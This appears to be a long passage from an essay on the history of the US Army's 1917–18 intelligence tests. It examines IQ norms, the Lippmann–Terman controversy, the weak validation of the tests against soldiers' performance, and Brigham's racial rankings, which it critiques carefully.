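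The average mental age of a sample of 93,955 men of the white draft was 13.14 years. The Army's official report, as quoted in Arnold-Forster's *Democracy and Expertise in the Lippmann-Terman Controversy*, gives 13.08, a trivial difference.

### The average soldier's IQ

An adult's IQ needs one more rule. Scores on these tests stop rising at some point in youth, so it would be absurd to go on dividing by a man's real age. Someone with a mental age of 16 would have an IQ of 100 at sixteen and 50 at thirty-two, without having lost anything. Terman therefore counted everyone over 16 as exactly 16. He admitted that nobody knew just where mental growth ended. Under this rule, the average soldier's IQ is

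100 × 13.14 / 16 ≈ 82.

That is the same IQ as the fourteen-year-old's in the earlier example, and Terman classed it as dull. Only about a tenth of the schoolchildren he and his colleagues tested had an IQ of 85 or less. Yet the soldier would have looked ordinary in his camp. About 30 per cent of the men earned an A, a B or a C+, and the next 25 per cent earned a C, so the median grade was a C.

The two descriptions conflict because they use different reference groups. The letter grade compared the soldier with other soldiers, while the IQ compared him with an "average adult" whom Terman had derived from 62 business men and students. That "average adult" turned out to be well above the average of the draft. According to Terman's book, an IQ of 100 means average intelligence, so if a very large group of ordinary men averages 82, the mark for 100 was set too high. The white draft left out women,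 black soldiers and officers, but it represented American adults far better than Terman's 62 people did.

Terman had found the same fault in other people's scales. He wrote that Binet's tests were too hard at the upper end, so that the average fourteen-year-old had an IQ of 85 or 90 and far too many adults seemed "feeble-minded". Of 104 adults with Stanford–Binet mental ages between 12 and 14, half scored below 12 on Goddard's version. Terman concluded that the scale was wrong, not that American fourteen-year-olds were dull, and he changed the scale. If he had treated the adult levels the same way after the war, he would have lowered them until the average adult scored 100.

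The figure of 13.14 also gives very little information about the soldiers' minds. It means the average man did about as well on these tasks as the average Californian child of just over 13. A boy who runs every day at school may beat his father over a mile, but that doesn't mean his father has a child's body. The schoolboy has an advantage on the mental tests too, because he spends his days doing sums and explaining words, while the soldier may have left school ten years earlier. The tests gave the soldier no credit for whatever he had learned since about running a farm or bringing up a family.

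Brigham made much the same argument. He wrote that "nothing could be more ridiculous" than the claim that the average citizen had the mental age of a child of thirteen. The critics were grading 93,955 soldiers, and through them the whole country, by a standard that rested on "some 82 fourteen year old children" who happened to take the test in California. He thought "mental age" was bad slang for a total score, and he wanted people to treat it "as a score, not as a diagnosis". (He was less careful later in the same book, where he counted how many immigrants from each country fell below a mental age of eight.)

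### Lippmann's attack and Terman's reply

By 1922 many people were using the figure to argue against democracy. Arnold-Forster describes how Lothrop Stoddard, a white supremacist historian, used the Army results to call for a "Neo-Aristocracy". The critic H. L. Mencken simply enjoyed the news. According to English's *Is America Feeble-minded?* (1922), he misquoted an article about the tests and decided that all his earlier estimates of American stupidity had been too low.

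The journalist Walter Lippmann answered Stoddard in October 1922, in the first of six articles for *The New Republic*, some of which are reprinted as Lippmann's *Debunking Intelligence Experts* (1922). Stoddard had written that the average mental age of Americans was only about fourteen. Lippmann called this "nonsense" rather than merely incorrect, because average adults cannot be less intelligent than average adults. He compared it to saying that the average mile was three-quarters of a mile long. Like Brigham, Lippmann traced the idea to 82 schoolchildren in California. For adults, he wrote, Stoddard had trusted the average of about 400 Californians over that of 1,700,000 soldiers. Lippmann thought the Army results had discredited the Stanford measure of adult intelligence.

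Lippmann thought the tests had, on the whole, given the Army the quick way to sort recruits that it needed. He compared a tester to someone who sorts a heap of pebbles without scales, by holding each pebble against one that seems about average. The tester can put the pebbles in order this way but cannot learn what they weigh. Lippmann also quoted a warning by Yerkes and a colleague, Clarence Yoakum, that the Army test "was not prepared for civilian use" and would serve other purposes only within limits.

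Terman (1922) replied on 27 December in *The Great Conspiracy*. Much of the reply is sarcasm. He proposed, for example, that somebody endow a bureau of nursery research so that Lippmann could find out which safety pins raise a baby's IQ. But he answered the complaint about the Californian children seriously. Psychologists had since given the Army tests themselves to large groups of schoolchildren and worked out separate norms for Alpha, Beta and Yerkes's point scale. On each test, the average drafted man scored lower than the average fourteen-year-old at school.

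This is a good answer, and the small number of children mattered less than Lippmann and Brigham suggested. Terman and colleagues had reported that the middle half of the fourteen-year-olds spanned about 26 months in mental age. With that spread, the average of 82 children chosen at random would probably be within about five months of the true one. A different 82 might have averaged 12.8 or 13.5 instead of 13.14, but would have been very unlikely to average 16. The separate norms make it even less likely that the result was peculiar to the Californian sample. They leave some doubt about which children were still in school at fourteen, since some had already left for work.

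Terman was therefore right about where the number came from, but Lippmann was right about what it could mean. If grown men score below fourteen-year-old schoolchildren on every test, the natural conclusion is that adults in general do about as well on such tests as children of thirteen or fourteen, perhaps because they are out of practice or had less schooling. Terman came close to saying this when he wrote that psychologists who accepted the Army figures at face value thought the fourteen-year tests should be renamed "Average Adult" tests. He added that the new name would not change the soldiers' average mental age. That is true, but it would raise the average soldier's IQ from 82 to 94, because mental age would be divided by 14 instead of 16.

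The two men also argued about the soldiers with the highest grade. Stoddard had treated the 4½ per cent who earned an A as the talented part of the nation. Lippmann answered that this share depended on the time limits, and that more men would have earned an A if they had been given more time. Terman responded with the double-time experiment, in which the men came out in almost the same order as before. This does not meet the objection, because many more men can pass the mark for an A while the order stays the same. Near the end, Terman conceded the more important point that the tests did not measure pure intelligence. He said they measured "native ability plus other things", and that psychologists did not yet know how much the other things mattered.

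### Wechsler's comparison with other adults

The American psychologist David Wechsler published *The Measurement of Adult Intelligence* in 1939. According to HistoryofMedicine.com's entry *Wechsler, David*, most tests given to adults until then had no norms for anyone over 18, and his scale was the first attempt at one made specifically for adults. Wechsler thought the Binet tests were too narrow and unsuitable for adults. He dropped mental age and compared each person with others of the same age, a method that Encyclopedia.com's *Wechsler, David* calls the deviation quotient.

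In its usual modern form, the calculation is

IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − average for the age group) / standard deviation of the age group.

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores in a group spread around their average. Someone who scores the average for his age gets 100, whatever that average is, and someone one standard deviation above it gets 115.

The Army figures show how much difference this makes. Suppose the soldiers are the reference group, with an average mental age of 13.14 and a standard deviation of 2.8 years, which is roughly the spread among the 653 men who took the Stanford–Binet. Three men would then score as follows:

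| Mental age | IQ by Terman's rule | IQ compared with other soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 75 | 94 |
| 13.14 | 82 | 100 |
| 16 | 100 | 115 |

The men's answers are the same in both columns. The first man is near the border of "feeble-mindedness" by Terman's rule but slightly below average when compared with soldiers.

Wechsler's method also required separate norms for different ages. Under Terman's rule, an 18-year-old and a 60-year-old man who both had a mental age of 12 would each have an IQ of 75. Wechsler's method compares each with his own age group, so if 60-year-olds generally do worse on a test than 18-year-olds, the older man gets a higher IQ for the same answers.

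## Checking the Army tests against soldiers' performance

The psychologists needed a criterion outside the tests to find out whether scores predicted who would make a good sergeant. Norms could not show this, even if they were drawn from soldiers. Brigham wrote that even if a scale had perfect score distributions and its parts agreed closely, psychologists would need "outside criteria to prove that we were measuring intelligence". The Army had a slightly different aim, to find out who would do well as a soldier. Some of Brigham's evidence bears on intelligence and some on soldiering. Much of it comes from *Army Mental Tests*, a 24-page pamphlet that the psychologists prepared in 1918 for examiners and for the officers who assigned men.

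### Agreement with other tests

The easiest check was to give the same men a second test. Beta's correlations of 0.727 with the Stanford–Binet and 0.811 with Alpha came from checks of this kind. The psychologists' shortened individual examinations also agreed very closely with the full versions, with correlations of 0.91 for the Stanford–Binet, 0.934 for Yerkes's point scale and 0.97 for the construction puzzles. The short set of puzzles correlated at 0.84 with the Stanford–Binet.

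These results justified using the quicker test, and they make it very likely that the tests had something in common. But if the Stanford–Binet was a poor guide to some quality in adults, a test that agreed with it was probably a poor guide too. Terman's outside evidence for the Stanford–Binet came from children, whose scores correlated at 0.45 with the quality of their schoolwork. Nobody had shown that the Stanford–Binet identified good soldiers, so Beta's agreement with it could not show that Beta did.

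It is tempting to chain the two results together: Beta goes with the Stanford–Binet, the Stanford–Binet goes with schoolwork, and so Beta must go with schoolwork. Correlations do not work like that. If a first test correlates at a with a second, and the second correlates at b with some outcome, the first test's correlation with the outcome can lie anywhere between

ab − √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)] and ab + √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)].

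With a = 0.727 and b = 0.45, the range runs from −0.29 to 0.94. The extremes are very unlikely, and the middle, about 0.33, is a reasonable guess. The guess is shaky here because one figure comes from soldiers and the other from schoolchildren.

### Schooling as cause or effect

Brigham thought the "best proof" of the tests was their relation to education. Among the 653 men who took all three examinations, the number of school grades a man reported correlated at 0.75 with his Alpha score, 0.67 with his Beta score and 0.65 with his Stanford–Binet score. The eight individual Alpha subtests had correlations with schooling from 0.60 to 0.74.

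These high correlations could mean that schooling raised men's scores or that cleverer men had stayed at school longer. Brigham preferred the second explanation. Of every thousand native-born white recruits who had started school, only 490 had reached the eighth grade, 95 had finished high school and 10 had finished college. He believed schools had weeded out the less intelligent at each stage, though he admitted he could not tell how many boys had left for lack of money.

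Echterbecker (1919), in *The Dartmouth S. A. T. C. and the Army Intelligence Tests*, found the same pattern at Dartmouth College and gave it the first explanation. The college's psychology department had given the Army test to 595 students in military training, and 420 of them earned an A. Scores were higher in each successive year of the four college classes, which Echterbecker called "a distinct gain in intelligence with each year spent at Dartmouth". Brigham would presumably have said that the weaker students had dropped out. Neither man had tested the same students twice, which was necessary to decide between the two explanations.

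Another problem for Brigham's argument is that Alpha, which needed the most reading, had the highest of the three correlations with schooling. If a close correlation with schooling proves that a test measures intelligence, a spelling examination might be a better intelligence test than any of the three. Beta's 0.67 is harder to explain by reading ability, although men who had been to school were also more used to pencils and timed work.

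The Army's statisticians tried to separate ability from education by comparing the Alpha scores of 660 officers who had never gone beyond the eighth grade with those of 13,943 native-born white recruits who had. The officers scored slightly higher, even though every recruit had more schooling than any of the officers. Brigham called this a "crucial test" and thought it refuted the objection that officers scored well only because of their education.

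This does show that Alpha was not simply a count of years at school. But the 660 officers were far from typical of men with little schooling. Nearly half of all officers were college graduates, so a man who won a commission after eight grades or fewer must have had something else to recommend him, perhaps great ability, long service or a habit of reading. Their scores therefore don't show that schooling was no help, just as a team of short professional basketball players beating tall amateurs wouldn't show that height is no help. To learn how much schooling added to a score, the statisticians would have needed to compare men who were alike in other ways but had left school at different ages.

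### Rank and occupation

Scores rose with rank. Officers did best, followed by candidates in the officers' training camps, sergeants, corporals, and other enlisted men. Almost 99 per cent of white officers scored above the average of the white draft.

Brigham expected only a small correlation between intelligence and rank in the long run, because he thought intelligence was one of several things a soldier needed. The Army's preference for educated men as officers probably explains much of a gap as wide as this one. The ranking is also a poor measure of merit among the officers themselves. Echterbecker reports that 79 per cent of engineer officers earned an A. *Status of Medical Profession in Army*, by Cobb and Yerkes, reports that medical officers scored about level with the quartermasters and lower than officers of every other branch except the dental and veterinary corps. These scores are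 no reason to think that the Army's doctors were worse at their work than its engineers were at theirs. Engineers may have scored higher because the test included 20 arithmetic problems and a series of numbers to continue.

The same difficulty affects the chart of civilian trades that Brigham reproduced, which runs from labourers and miners at the bottom to accountants, civil engineers and Army engineer officers at the top. Its caption refers to "success in civil occupations", but the chart shows which occupation each man had, not how well he did in it. A personnel officer could learn from it that bookkeepers usually outscored bakers, but not whether a baker with a B made better bread than a baker with a D, which would have been more useful for choosing a baker. The chart could not replace the follow-up study that Terman had called for in 1916.

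### The best and poorest privates

A more direct check used the opinions of officers who knew the men. Sixty company commanders each named about ten of their best privates and ten of their poorest, and the psychologists looked up the scores and charted them for 606 of the best and 582 of the poorest. The best privates scored between the corporals and white recruits in general, and the poorest scored below the recruits. Scores were lower still among 147 men whom officers at Camp Custer considered of low military value and 255 whom officers at Camp Hancock considered unteachable.

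This is evidence about soldiering, and it covers privates, who made up most of the Army. Brigham saw a "close correspondence" between the tests and the commanders' judgments, but he printed no correlation, and comparing extremes makes a relationship look closer than it is. An infantry company at full strength had about 250 men, so each commander named only roughly the top and bottom 4 per cent. If merit follows a bell curve, those two groups are about 4.3 standard deviations apart. Even if the correlation between merit and test score across the whole company were only 0.3, the two groups would differ in average score by about 0.3 × 4.3, or 1.3 standard deviations, which would look impressive on a chart. But the score would still be a poor way to tell apart two privates from the middle of the company.

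The two judgments may also have had a common cause. A recruit who spoke little English would have trouble with both Alpha and his sergeant's orders, and his commander might well count him among the ten poorest. The score would then have predicted his first weeks in camp correctly, without showing how he would do after he learned English.

### Contamination of the criterion

The commanders' ratings are also a less reliable check on the tests if the commanders already knew the soldiers' scores. Suppose the van company's driving instructor had seen the reading scores before he rated the five drivers. He might have rated E, who had the top score, more generously and A more harshly. The ratings would then have correlated with the reading scores even if reading had nothing to do with driving, and the correlation would have been perfect if he had simply copied the scores into his ratings. Psychologists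 call this problem criterion contamination.

Brigham described the officers' ratings as "independently made", after weeks of observation, but he did not explain how the test scores had been kept from the officers. The Army normally passed the scores on. Recruits took the tests during their first two weeks in camp, and Yerkes reported in 1918 that the examiners sent the results immediately to the camp's personnel officer. Warne and colleagues note that the results also went to commanding officers, and that the examiners told the men taking Alpha that this would happen. A commander could therefore have known a man's letter grade almost from the day they met.

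Scores could also influence a criterion indirectly. By April 1918 Yerkes was listing, among the benefits of the trial, the discovery of exceptionally intelligent men who could be sent to the officers' training camps. His 1919 report adds schools for non-commissioned officers, the corporals and sergeants. If a high score helped a private become a sergeant, sergeants' high scores are partly a result of using the test to select them.

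None of this shows that the sixty commanders had looked at the scores. Some officers ignored them, and their ratings would have been as independent as Brigham said. The wide gap between officers and recruits is also mostly unaffected by this objection, because many officers held their commissions before the examiners reached them. Contamination probably matters most for the sergeants and corporals and for later classes of officer candidates. A simple remedy was to test everyone, lock the scores away until the officers had made their judgments, and then compare the two. This was hard to do in wartime because the Army would have had to do without the scores in the meantime.

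### The 1,375 officer candidates

The best check on Alpha followed 1,375 men through the officers' training camps. About 91 per cent of the candidates who had scored above C+ (an A or a B) won commissions, while about 58 per cent of those who had scored below C+ failed. Neither figure includes the men who scored C+.

The relationship is strong, and the outcome mattered to the Army. In the lower group, 58 per cent failed, but about 42 per cent succeeded. If the Army had made C+ a strict cut-off, it would have lost about 42 officers for every 58 failures it avoided. Such a rule makes sense only if wasting a place in a training camp is at least about three-quarters as harmful as losing an officer, and in 1918 the Army needed officers badly.

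To work out how many mistakes the cut-off would have caused, one needs the size of each group as well as the percentages. The published chart does not show these sizes, because it draws every grade as a bar of the same height. Echterbecker gives the grades of the officer-training group at Camp Devens, where 85 per cent of the men had an A or a B and nearly 4 per cent were below C+. The table applies the success rates to 1,375 candidates with that mix of grades, and then to an invented class with weaker scores, in which half are above C+ and 30 per cent are below it.

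| | Mix of grades as at Camp Devens | Invented weaker class |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates above C+ | 1,169 | 688 |
| Of these, admitted but failed (9%) | 105 | 62 |
| Candidates below C+ | 55 | 412 |
| Of these, rejected though they would have succeeded (42%) | 23 | 173 |

The success rates are identical in both classes. In the first, the main problem is high scorers who fail, and the cut-off does not exclude them. In the second, the cut-off excludes 173 men who would have become officers.

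A lower cut-off would have had better support. Brigham wrote that candidates with a C− or a D had only a very slight chance of a commission, so most of the successful men in the lower group must have had a C. But he also said that far fewer candidates had these grades. If the mix of grades was like that at Camp Devens, about 55 men would have scored below C+, and the bar for D might have represented four or five.

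These rates also do not describe recruits in general, because regiments had recommended every candidate after what Brigham called a very rigid selection. A man who got into the camp with a C had presumably impressed somebody in other ways, so the average recruit with a C would probably have done worse. A commission was also a training camp's judgment, made at the end of the course, before the new officer had led anybody in battle. The organisation making that judgment was using test scores to find promising men.

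### Flying and combat

None of the checks that Brigham reported for Alpha and Beta compared scores with conduct in combat. Most recruits took the tests in the last seven months of the war, and psychologists in the United States could not easily find out how a soldier had behaved in battle in France.

Psychologists came closer to such a check with aviators. From June 1917 they tried 23 tests on about 75 cadets, ranging from reaction time on a tilting platform to the effect of a revolver shot on pulse, breathing and arithmetic. They planned to compare the results with the men's flying school records, but the Army sent some cadets overseas too soon, and the psychologists obtained records for only 25. In a separate trial of just over 50 cadets in San Diego, five of the six men with the lowest combined scores later had to give up flying because they could not learn it. This result is promising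 but rests on very few people. In the spring of 1918, psychologists tried the better tests on 100 especially skilled flyers, 100 relatively poor ones and 100 candidates of unknown ability.

Edward Thorndike, a psychologist who advised the air service, then used the records of more than 2,000 flyers to study success in combat, or "over the lines". He compared it with intellectual ability, age, athletic ability, business achievement and several other characteristics. Yerkes's account does not give the size of any relationship, and evidence about pilots would in any case be a weak guide to how infantrymen perform.

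In the aviation research, a Navy doctor named Parsons found no relationship between flying ability and how long a man's eyes kept flickering after someone spun him round. Thorndike's results agreed. A pilot has to keep his bearings in a turn, so without flying records to compare it with, the spinning test might have seemed as sensible as any of the others.

### Placement, training and discharge

The evidence for using Alpha to place soldiers was stronger for some decisions than for others. Alpha ranked men well enough on average to help an officer form companies of roughly equal ability, because errors about individuals would mostly cancel out. The evidence for using it to give a particular man a particular job was much weaker. The Army sensibly had separate trade tests for skilled workers, which about 130,000 men had taken by the armistice.

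Beta had weaker support for either purpose. Its correlations with schooling and with the Stanford–Binet came from white men born in English-speaking countries. Yet in the samples Brigham analysed, Beta was the final test for 61 per cent of black soldiers, compared with 25 per cent of the white draft.

For training, the results from the officer candidates justified treating a high Alpha score as a good sign and a very low one as a reason to examine a man more closely, but they did not justify a strict cut-off at C+. The Army also used scores to group men by how fast they were expected to learn. The low scores of the "unteachable" men at Camp Hancock give this practice some support, but validating it would have required training some companies in ability groups and others in mixed groups, then comparing how well the men learned. Brigham's checks did not include such a trial.

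Of the three, discharge had the weakest evidence behind it, although removing unfit men was the programme's original purpose. The psychologists had found that men whom officers considered useless mostly scored low. The Army needed to know whether men who scored low were mostly useless, and the two proportions can be very different. In a hypothetical camp of 10,000 men, 100 are truly unteachable and 80 of these score very low. If 10 per cent of the other 9,900 also score very low, only 80 of the 1,070 low scorers, or about 7 per cent, are unteachable.

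The Army guarded against this error by using the group tests as a first screen. Individual examinations followed, and a psychiatrist then considered the men who seemed mentally deficient. A screen needs less evidence than a final decision, since a later examination can correct a false alarm. But the evidence for the individual examinations had the same gap, because nobody had established the mental age below which a man could not serve.

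Yerkes nevertheless thought it "extremely improbable" that many of the men found to have a mental age under ten were worth the cost of their training. Examiners found 45,653 of these men between late April and the end of November 1918. Over the same months, they recommended only 27,052 men for discharge, for labour battalions or for the development battalions that gave doubtful men preliminary training. Even if all 27,052 had a mental age under ten, more than 18,000 other men in that group received none of these recommendations. Yerkes could have tested his opinion by finding out how those others performed as soldiers, but he offered no figures about them.

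## What the Army and others did with the scores

After each test, clerks used stencils to count the right answers and converted each total to a letter. A grade of B required half the marks on Alpha but three-quarters on Beta, where scores were higher. The psychologists also told officers roughly what to expect of men with each grade.

| Grade | Alpha score (of 212) | Beta score (of 118) | Share of men | What officers were to expect |
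|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 135–212 | 100–118 | 4–5% | An officer, if he could also lead |
| B | 105–134 | 90–99 | 8–10% | Some officers, many sergeants and corporals |
| C+ | 75–104 | 80–89 | 15–18% | Sergeants and corporals, now and then an officer |
| C | 45–74 | 65–79 | About 25% | An excellent private |
| C− | 25–44 | 45–64 | About 20% | Usually a good private for routine work |
| D | 15–24 | 20–44 | About 15% | A fair soldier, slow to learn |
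| D− | 0–14 | 0–19 | The rest, with E | Very low intelligence, but fit for regular service |
| E | 0–14 | 0–19 | The rest, with D− | Unfit for regular service |

D− and E covered exactly the same scores. An examiner chose between them by judging whether the man could serve, so nobody could get an E from the group tests alone.

Suppose a recruit who reads a little scores 11 on Alpha. Under the Army's plan, he then takes Beta, where he scores 17, and a psychologist examines him individually for 30 to 90 minutes. The psychologist may decide that he will manage, give him a D−, and send him to a regiment. Or he may give him an E and recommend a special unit or discharge, though a psychiatrist and the medical officers must also agree to a discharge. Suppose another recruit scores 60 on Alpha. He gets a C, and the personnel officer receives the letter grade. No psychologist sees him again, so it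 is up to his own officers to notice if he would make a good lieutenant.

The testing began as a search for men like the first recruit. According to Yerkes, by the end of the 1917 trial the Army's medical inspector had listed two more purposes: classifying all the men by mental capacity and helping to select competent men for responsible positions. The Surgeon General then recommended testing every company officer, every candidate for the officers' training camps and every enlisted man. About 41,000 commissioned officers eventually took the tests.

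Most camps came to use the ratings in seven ways. They used low ratings to identify men who might be sent to a development battalion, sent to a labour battalion or discharged, and high ratings to identify candidates for promotion or for training as officers and sergeants. Personnel officers also used the ratings to spread ability evenly among the companies of a regiment, to avoid what Yerkes called "weak links in the army chain", and instructors used them to form faster and slower training groups. The psychologists also hoped that a rating would stop officers from mistaking a slow man for a disobedient one.

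Commanders differed in how much they used the scores. Warne and colleagues report that some officers ignored the ratings completely, and that the score had little or no noticeable effect on most men's time in the Army.

### Discharge, labour battalions and development battalions

Between 27 April and 30 November 1918, the examiners reported 7,749 men for discharge, or 0.5 per cent of those tested. They recommended 9,871 for labour battalions, which did simple manual work, and 9,432 for the development battalions, or a little over 0.6 per cent each. More than 98 per cent of the men tested received none of these recommendations.

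The psychologists could recommend men for discharge but had no power to discharge them, and Yerkes counted the men they recommended. Later writers often treat the recommendations as if the Army had carried them all out. Warne and colleagues, for example, write that 0.50 per cent of the men were discharged. The number discharged on these grounds may have been lower.

The rates also rose during the year. By 1 July 1918, Yerkes had counted slightly more than 0.25 per cent of men recommended for discharge and about 0.5 per cent for the special battalions. From April to November as a whole, the discharge rate was nearly twice as high and the special battalion rate more than twice as high. Later drafts may have brought in weaker men, or the examiners may have caught up on individual examinations they had postponed in the spring rush.

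It is hard to tell what rule the examiners followed. They found 4,744 men with a mental age below seven, 7,762 between seven and eight, and 14,566 between eight and nine. Those three groups total 27,072, and the three kinds of recommendation total 27,052. The close match might suggest that examiners used a mental age of nine as a rough cut-off, but it might equally be a coincidence, since the totals don't show whether they refer to the same men.

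No man left the Army on a test score alone, contrary to the usual picture of an intelligence test throwing out recruits. Psychologists spent more time with men who scored low. The Army used the scores mainly for placement, where an officer who had to assign several hundred strangers had one more piece of information about each of them, and could ignore it.

### The Army's verdict and Scott's trade tests

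About three-quarters of the commanders who knew the ratings from the trial had approved of them, and Yerkes, who was in charge of the testing service, wrote that opinion tended to become more favourable as officers got used to it. The War Department was more hesitant. The General Staff had been sceptical at first, and a committee of its War College Division made its own inquiry before the Secretary of War approved extending the testing to the whole Army. The Staff's Equipment Committee then refused to pay for the testing buildings in the approved plan until Congress had voted money for them, so the psychologists had to use existing buildings. The refusal may have been ordinary caution about public money more than a judgment on the tests.

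The Army ended the programme soon after the war. Behavioral Scientist takes this as a sign that the Army was "less than enthusiastic", but demobilisation is a simpler explanation for part of this, since an army that was sending its conscripts home had few recruits to sort. Lollar, Hamilton and Woody, in The Military Psychologist (2026), describe how the camp in Georgia that trained the examiners became a demobilisation camp in late 1918, which stopped all medical training there, including the psychologists' school. Still, Yerkes had planned to make recommendations about a psychological service for the permanent Army, and the Army did not keep using Alpha and Beta.

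The Army thought more highly of the work of Walter Dill Scott, a psychologist who ran a separate Committee on the Classification of Personnel. Scott's committee developed scales for selecting officers. It was also responsible for the trade tests, in which an examiner asked a man about the occupation he claimed to know and had him do some of its work. Scott received the Distinguished Service Medal in 1918. He was partly a rival of Yerkes, but he had also joined Yerkes's Psychology Committee in October 1917.

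A trade test is much easier to defend than Alpha for filling a particular job. If the Army needs a carpenter and a man makes a sound joint in front of the examiner, the examiner has seen a sample of the work. To use Alpha instead, he would need evidence that men who are good at analogies and number series make better carpenters. The trade test has a narrower use, though, because it cannot help place a nineteen-year-old who has no trade. A medal does not prove accuracy any more than the commanders' approval did, but Scott's committee had the advantage of answering a question that officers were already asking.

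### Schools, colleges and prisons

The psychologists were planning civilian uses for their work before the programme ended. *Psychologists and the War* (1972) records that Yerkes hoped the country would carry the war's "lesson in human engineering" into its civil institutions. Goddard, his colleague on the original committee, argued in a 1920 lecture that an efficient society gives people of each grade of intelligence work within their capacity, and recommended the beehive as a model. By March 1919 Yerkes was writing that the Army's work had "assured the immediate application" of mental ratings to placement in schools and industry. That claim is hard to reconcile with his warning, which Lippmann later quoted against Terman, that nobody had prepared the Army test for civilian use.

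Colleges were among the first to take up the Alpha test. In October 1919 Ohio State University gave it to nearly all of its 6,000 students. Brigham wrote that schools and industries had tried group tests with excellent results "from the standpoint of test administration". But a college can test hundreds of students and score their papers smoothly without knowing whether the scores should affect anyone's admission or course.

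The Army's letter grades did not suit college students very well. Fewer than one in twenty soldiers earned an A, but Echterbecker found that about seven in ten Dartmouth students did, so a dean could not have told most of his students apart from the letters alone.

Publishers kept issuing revised versions of Alpha for years. The First Nebraska Edition of 1937 removed dated questions and needless references to military life. It kept the customary norms on the grounds that each subtest was as hard as before, and its manual included no evidence of reliability or validity. Presumably its editors thought the original evidence still applied. Equal difficulty might justify keeping the norms, but it would not justify using the scores for whatever decision a buyer wanted to make.

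Carl Murchison took the tests further from their Army use by giving Alpha and Beta to convicts and collecting results from prisons in several parts of the country. He had trained as an examiner in Georgia and tested recruits at Camp Sherman in Ohio. In a 1926 book he ranked types of offender by their typical Alpha score, with embezzlers above men convicted of assault and battery. The Military Psychologist quotes his definition of intelligence as "whatever is expressed quantitatively as measured by the Alpha test", a definition that allows no outside evidence to count against the test.

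Edwin Boring, who had worked on the Army data himself, replied that Murchison's findings were statistically invalid and scientifically even worse. Murchison had refused to use statistical methods for judging whether a difference could be due to chance. His ranking is also hard to interpret. Embezzlers need a job that gives them access to other people's money, and such jobs usually go to people with some schooling. Convicts are also only the offenders whom the police caught. The ranking may be correct for the inmates of certain prisons without helping a judge or a warden decide how to treat any of them.

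Brigham later reused Alpha in a more defensible way. In 1925 he based an admissions test for Princeton on it, and the next year he developed that test into the SAT for the College Board, an association that ran entrance examinations. A college can at least check such scores against the grades its students go on to earn. Brigham nevertheless came to condemn how people used the SAT, according to Behavioral Scientist. *Inventing The SAT* (Owen, 1984) begins its history of the test with a passage from the book that had made Brigham's name, a warning about the "taint" of racial mixture.

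### Brigham's ranking of nationalities and races

*A Study of American Intelligence* was the most ambitious reuse of the Army scores. A lawyerly-sounding question from Charles W. Gould, an advocate of "pure-bred races" (and not to be confused with Stephen Jay Gould), had started Brigham on it, and Gould sponsored the work throughout. Brigham took the records of 81,465 white soldiers whom he counted as born in the United States, 12,492 born abroad and 23,596 black soldiers, and compared their averages on the combined scale. The native-born whites averaged 13.77, the foreign-born 12.05 and the black soldiers 10.41. (These are points on that scale, not years of mental age.)

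He was impressed by the number of men tested and thought the data a hundred times more reliable than all earlier studies of racial differences. He calculated that the gap in average score between native-born and foreign-born men was more than 92 times its probable error, a measure of how far chance might have shifted it. This rules out luck in the choice of soldiers, but it doesn't explain why the averages differed. Testing a million more men with the same schooling and the same command of English would not have answered that question.

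Brigham's figures for immigrants, arranged by how long they had lived in the country, were the most striking in the book:

| Years in the United States | Men | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 3,576 | 11.41 |
| 6–10 | 4,287 | 11.74 |
| 11–15 | 1,897 | 12.47 |
| 16–20 | 771 | 13.55 |
| Over 20 | 764 | 13.82 |

Immigrants who had lived in America longer scored higher, probably because time in the country made them better at American tests. Brigham instead concluded that the country was getting less intelligent immigrants every year.

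Both readings fit the table equally well. Suppose a man's score depends partly on the years he has spent in the country, with a gain of g points a year, and partly on when he arrived, with a change of q points for each later year of arrival:

score = constant + g × (years in the country) + q × (year of arrival)

All the men took the tests at about the same time, so a man's years in the country equal 1918 minus his year of arrival. Substituting this into the formula gives a slope of q − g for year of arrival. The table gives only this difference, which is roughly −0.1. If g is zero, each year's arrivals were less able than the last by a tenth of a point, as Brigham believed. If q is zero, every year's arrivals were equally able and each man gained a tenth of a point per year in the country. To separate the two, psychologists would have had to test a group of new arrivals and test them again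 some years later.

The last row makes Brigham's reading look especially doubtful. He noted that the draft's age limit was 31, so a man with more than twenty years in the country must have arrived at age ten or younger. These men had grown up in America, many had presumably gone to school there, and they scored the same as the native-born.

The Army's statisticians had seen the pattern and left the question open. They suggested that longer-settled men might be more comfortable with the examination, or that less able immigrants might have gone back to Europe. Brigham had a good answer to the second suggestion. About a third of immigrants did return, but they would have had to score extraordinarily low to produce so large a rise. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average of the newest group would have risen from 11.41 to only about 13.0 even if exactly the lowest-scoring third had left.

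His answer to the first suggestion was much worse. If the tests contained something "typically American", he wrote, "we are indeed fortunate, for this is America", and a man who could not cope with it had an undesirable trait. But newcomers can learn American ways, and his table was consistent with that. He had defended a claim about inborn intelligence by changing it into a claim about familiarity with the country. Understanding Race's *Yerkes Intelligence Test* takes the other view of the same evidence, that the scores tended to reflect years in the United States and knowledge of its dominant culture.

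Brigham then sorted the immigrants into three supposed European races, Nordic, Alpine and Mediterranean. The Army had recorded each man's birthplace but not his "race", so Brigham estimated how much of each "blood" every country contained. He relied on Charles Gould's advice and on popular racial theorists such as Madison Grant, and he apologised for making the estimates as a novice in anthropology. About two-thirds of his "Mediterranean" sample came from Italy. He ranked the Nordics first and the Mediterraneans last.

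The countries Brigham called Nordic had sent many of the earlier immigrants, while most Italians, Poles and Russians had come recently, so this ranking confounded race with length of residence. Brigham considered the objection but tested the wrong thing. He showed that a changing mixture of races could not account for the whole gap between old and new arrivals, when he needed to show that length of residence could not account for the gap between his races. Instead of returning to residence when the racial theory failed to explain the full decline, he added that each country must be sending worse people than before.

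He handled Jewish immigrants in a similar way. The Army had no separate figures for them, so he assumed that at least half of the Russian-born soldiers were Jewish. The Russian-born had a low average score, and he said this tended to disprove the popular belief that Jews were highly intelligent.

For black soldiers, the missing factor was schooling. More than half of those from the South had not gone beyond the third grade, and only 7 per cent had finished the eighth. In the North, a quarter had finished it, and northern black soldiers scored higher. Brigham accepted that education had some effect on the scores and that he could not work out how much, but he still declared that the army tests had demonstrated the intellectual superiority of his Nordic group. He also refused to compare black and white children with equal schooling, because he thought this would match superior black children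 with inferior white ones. Such a comparison can mislead, since people who get the same schooling against different odds may differ in other ways. But Brigham assumed that black children left school early because they were less able. He needed to prove this, because their schools were segregated and badly funded.

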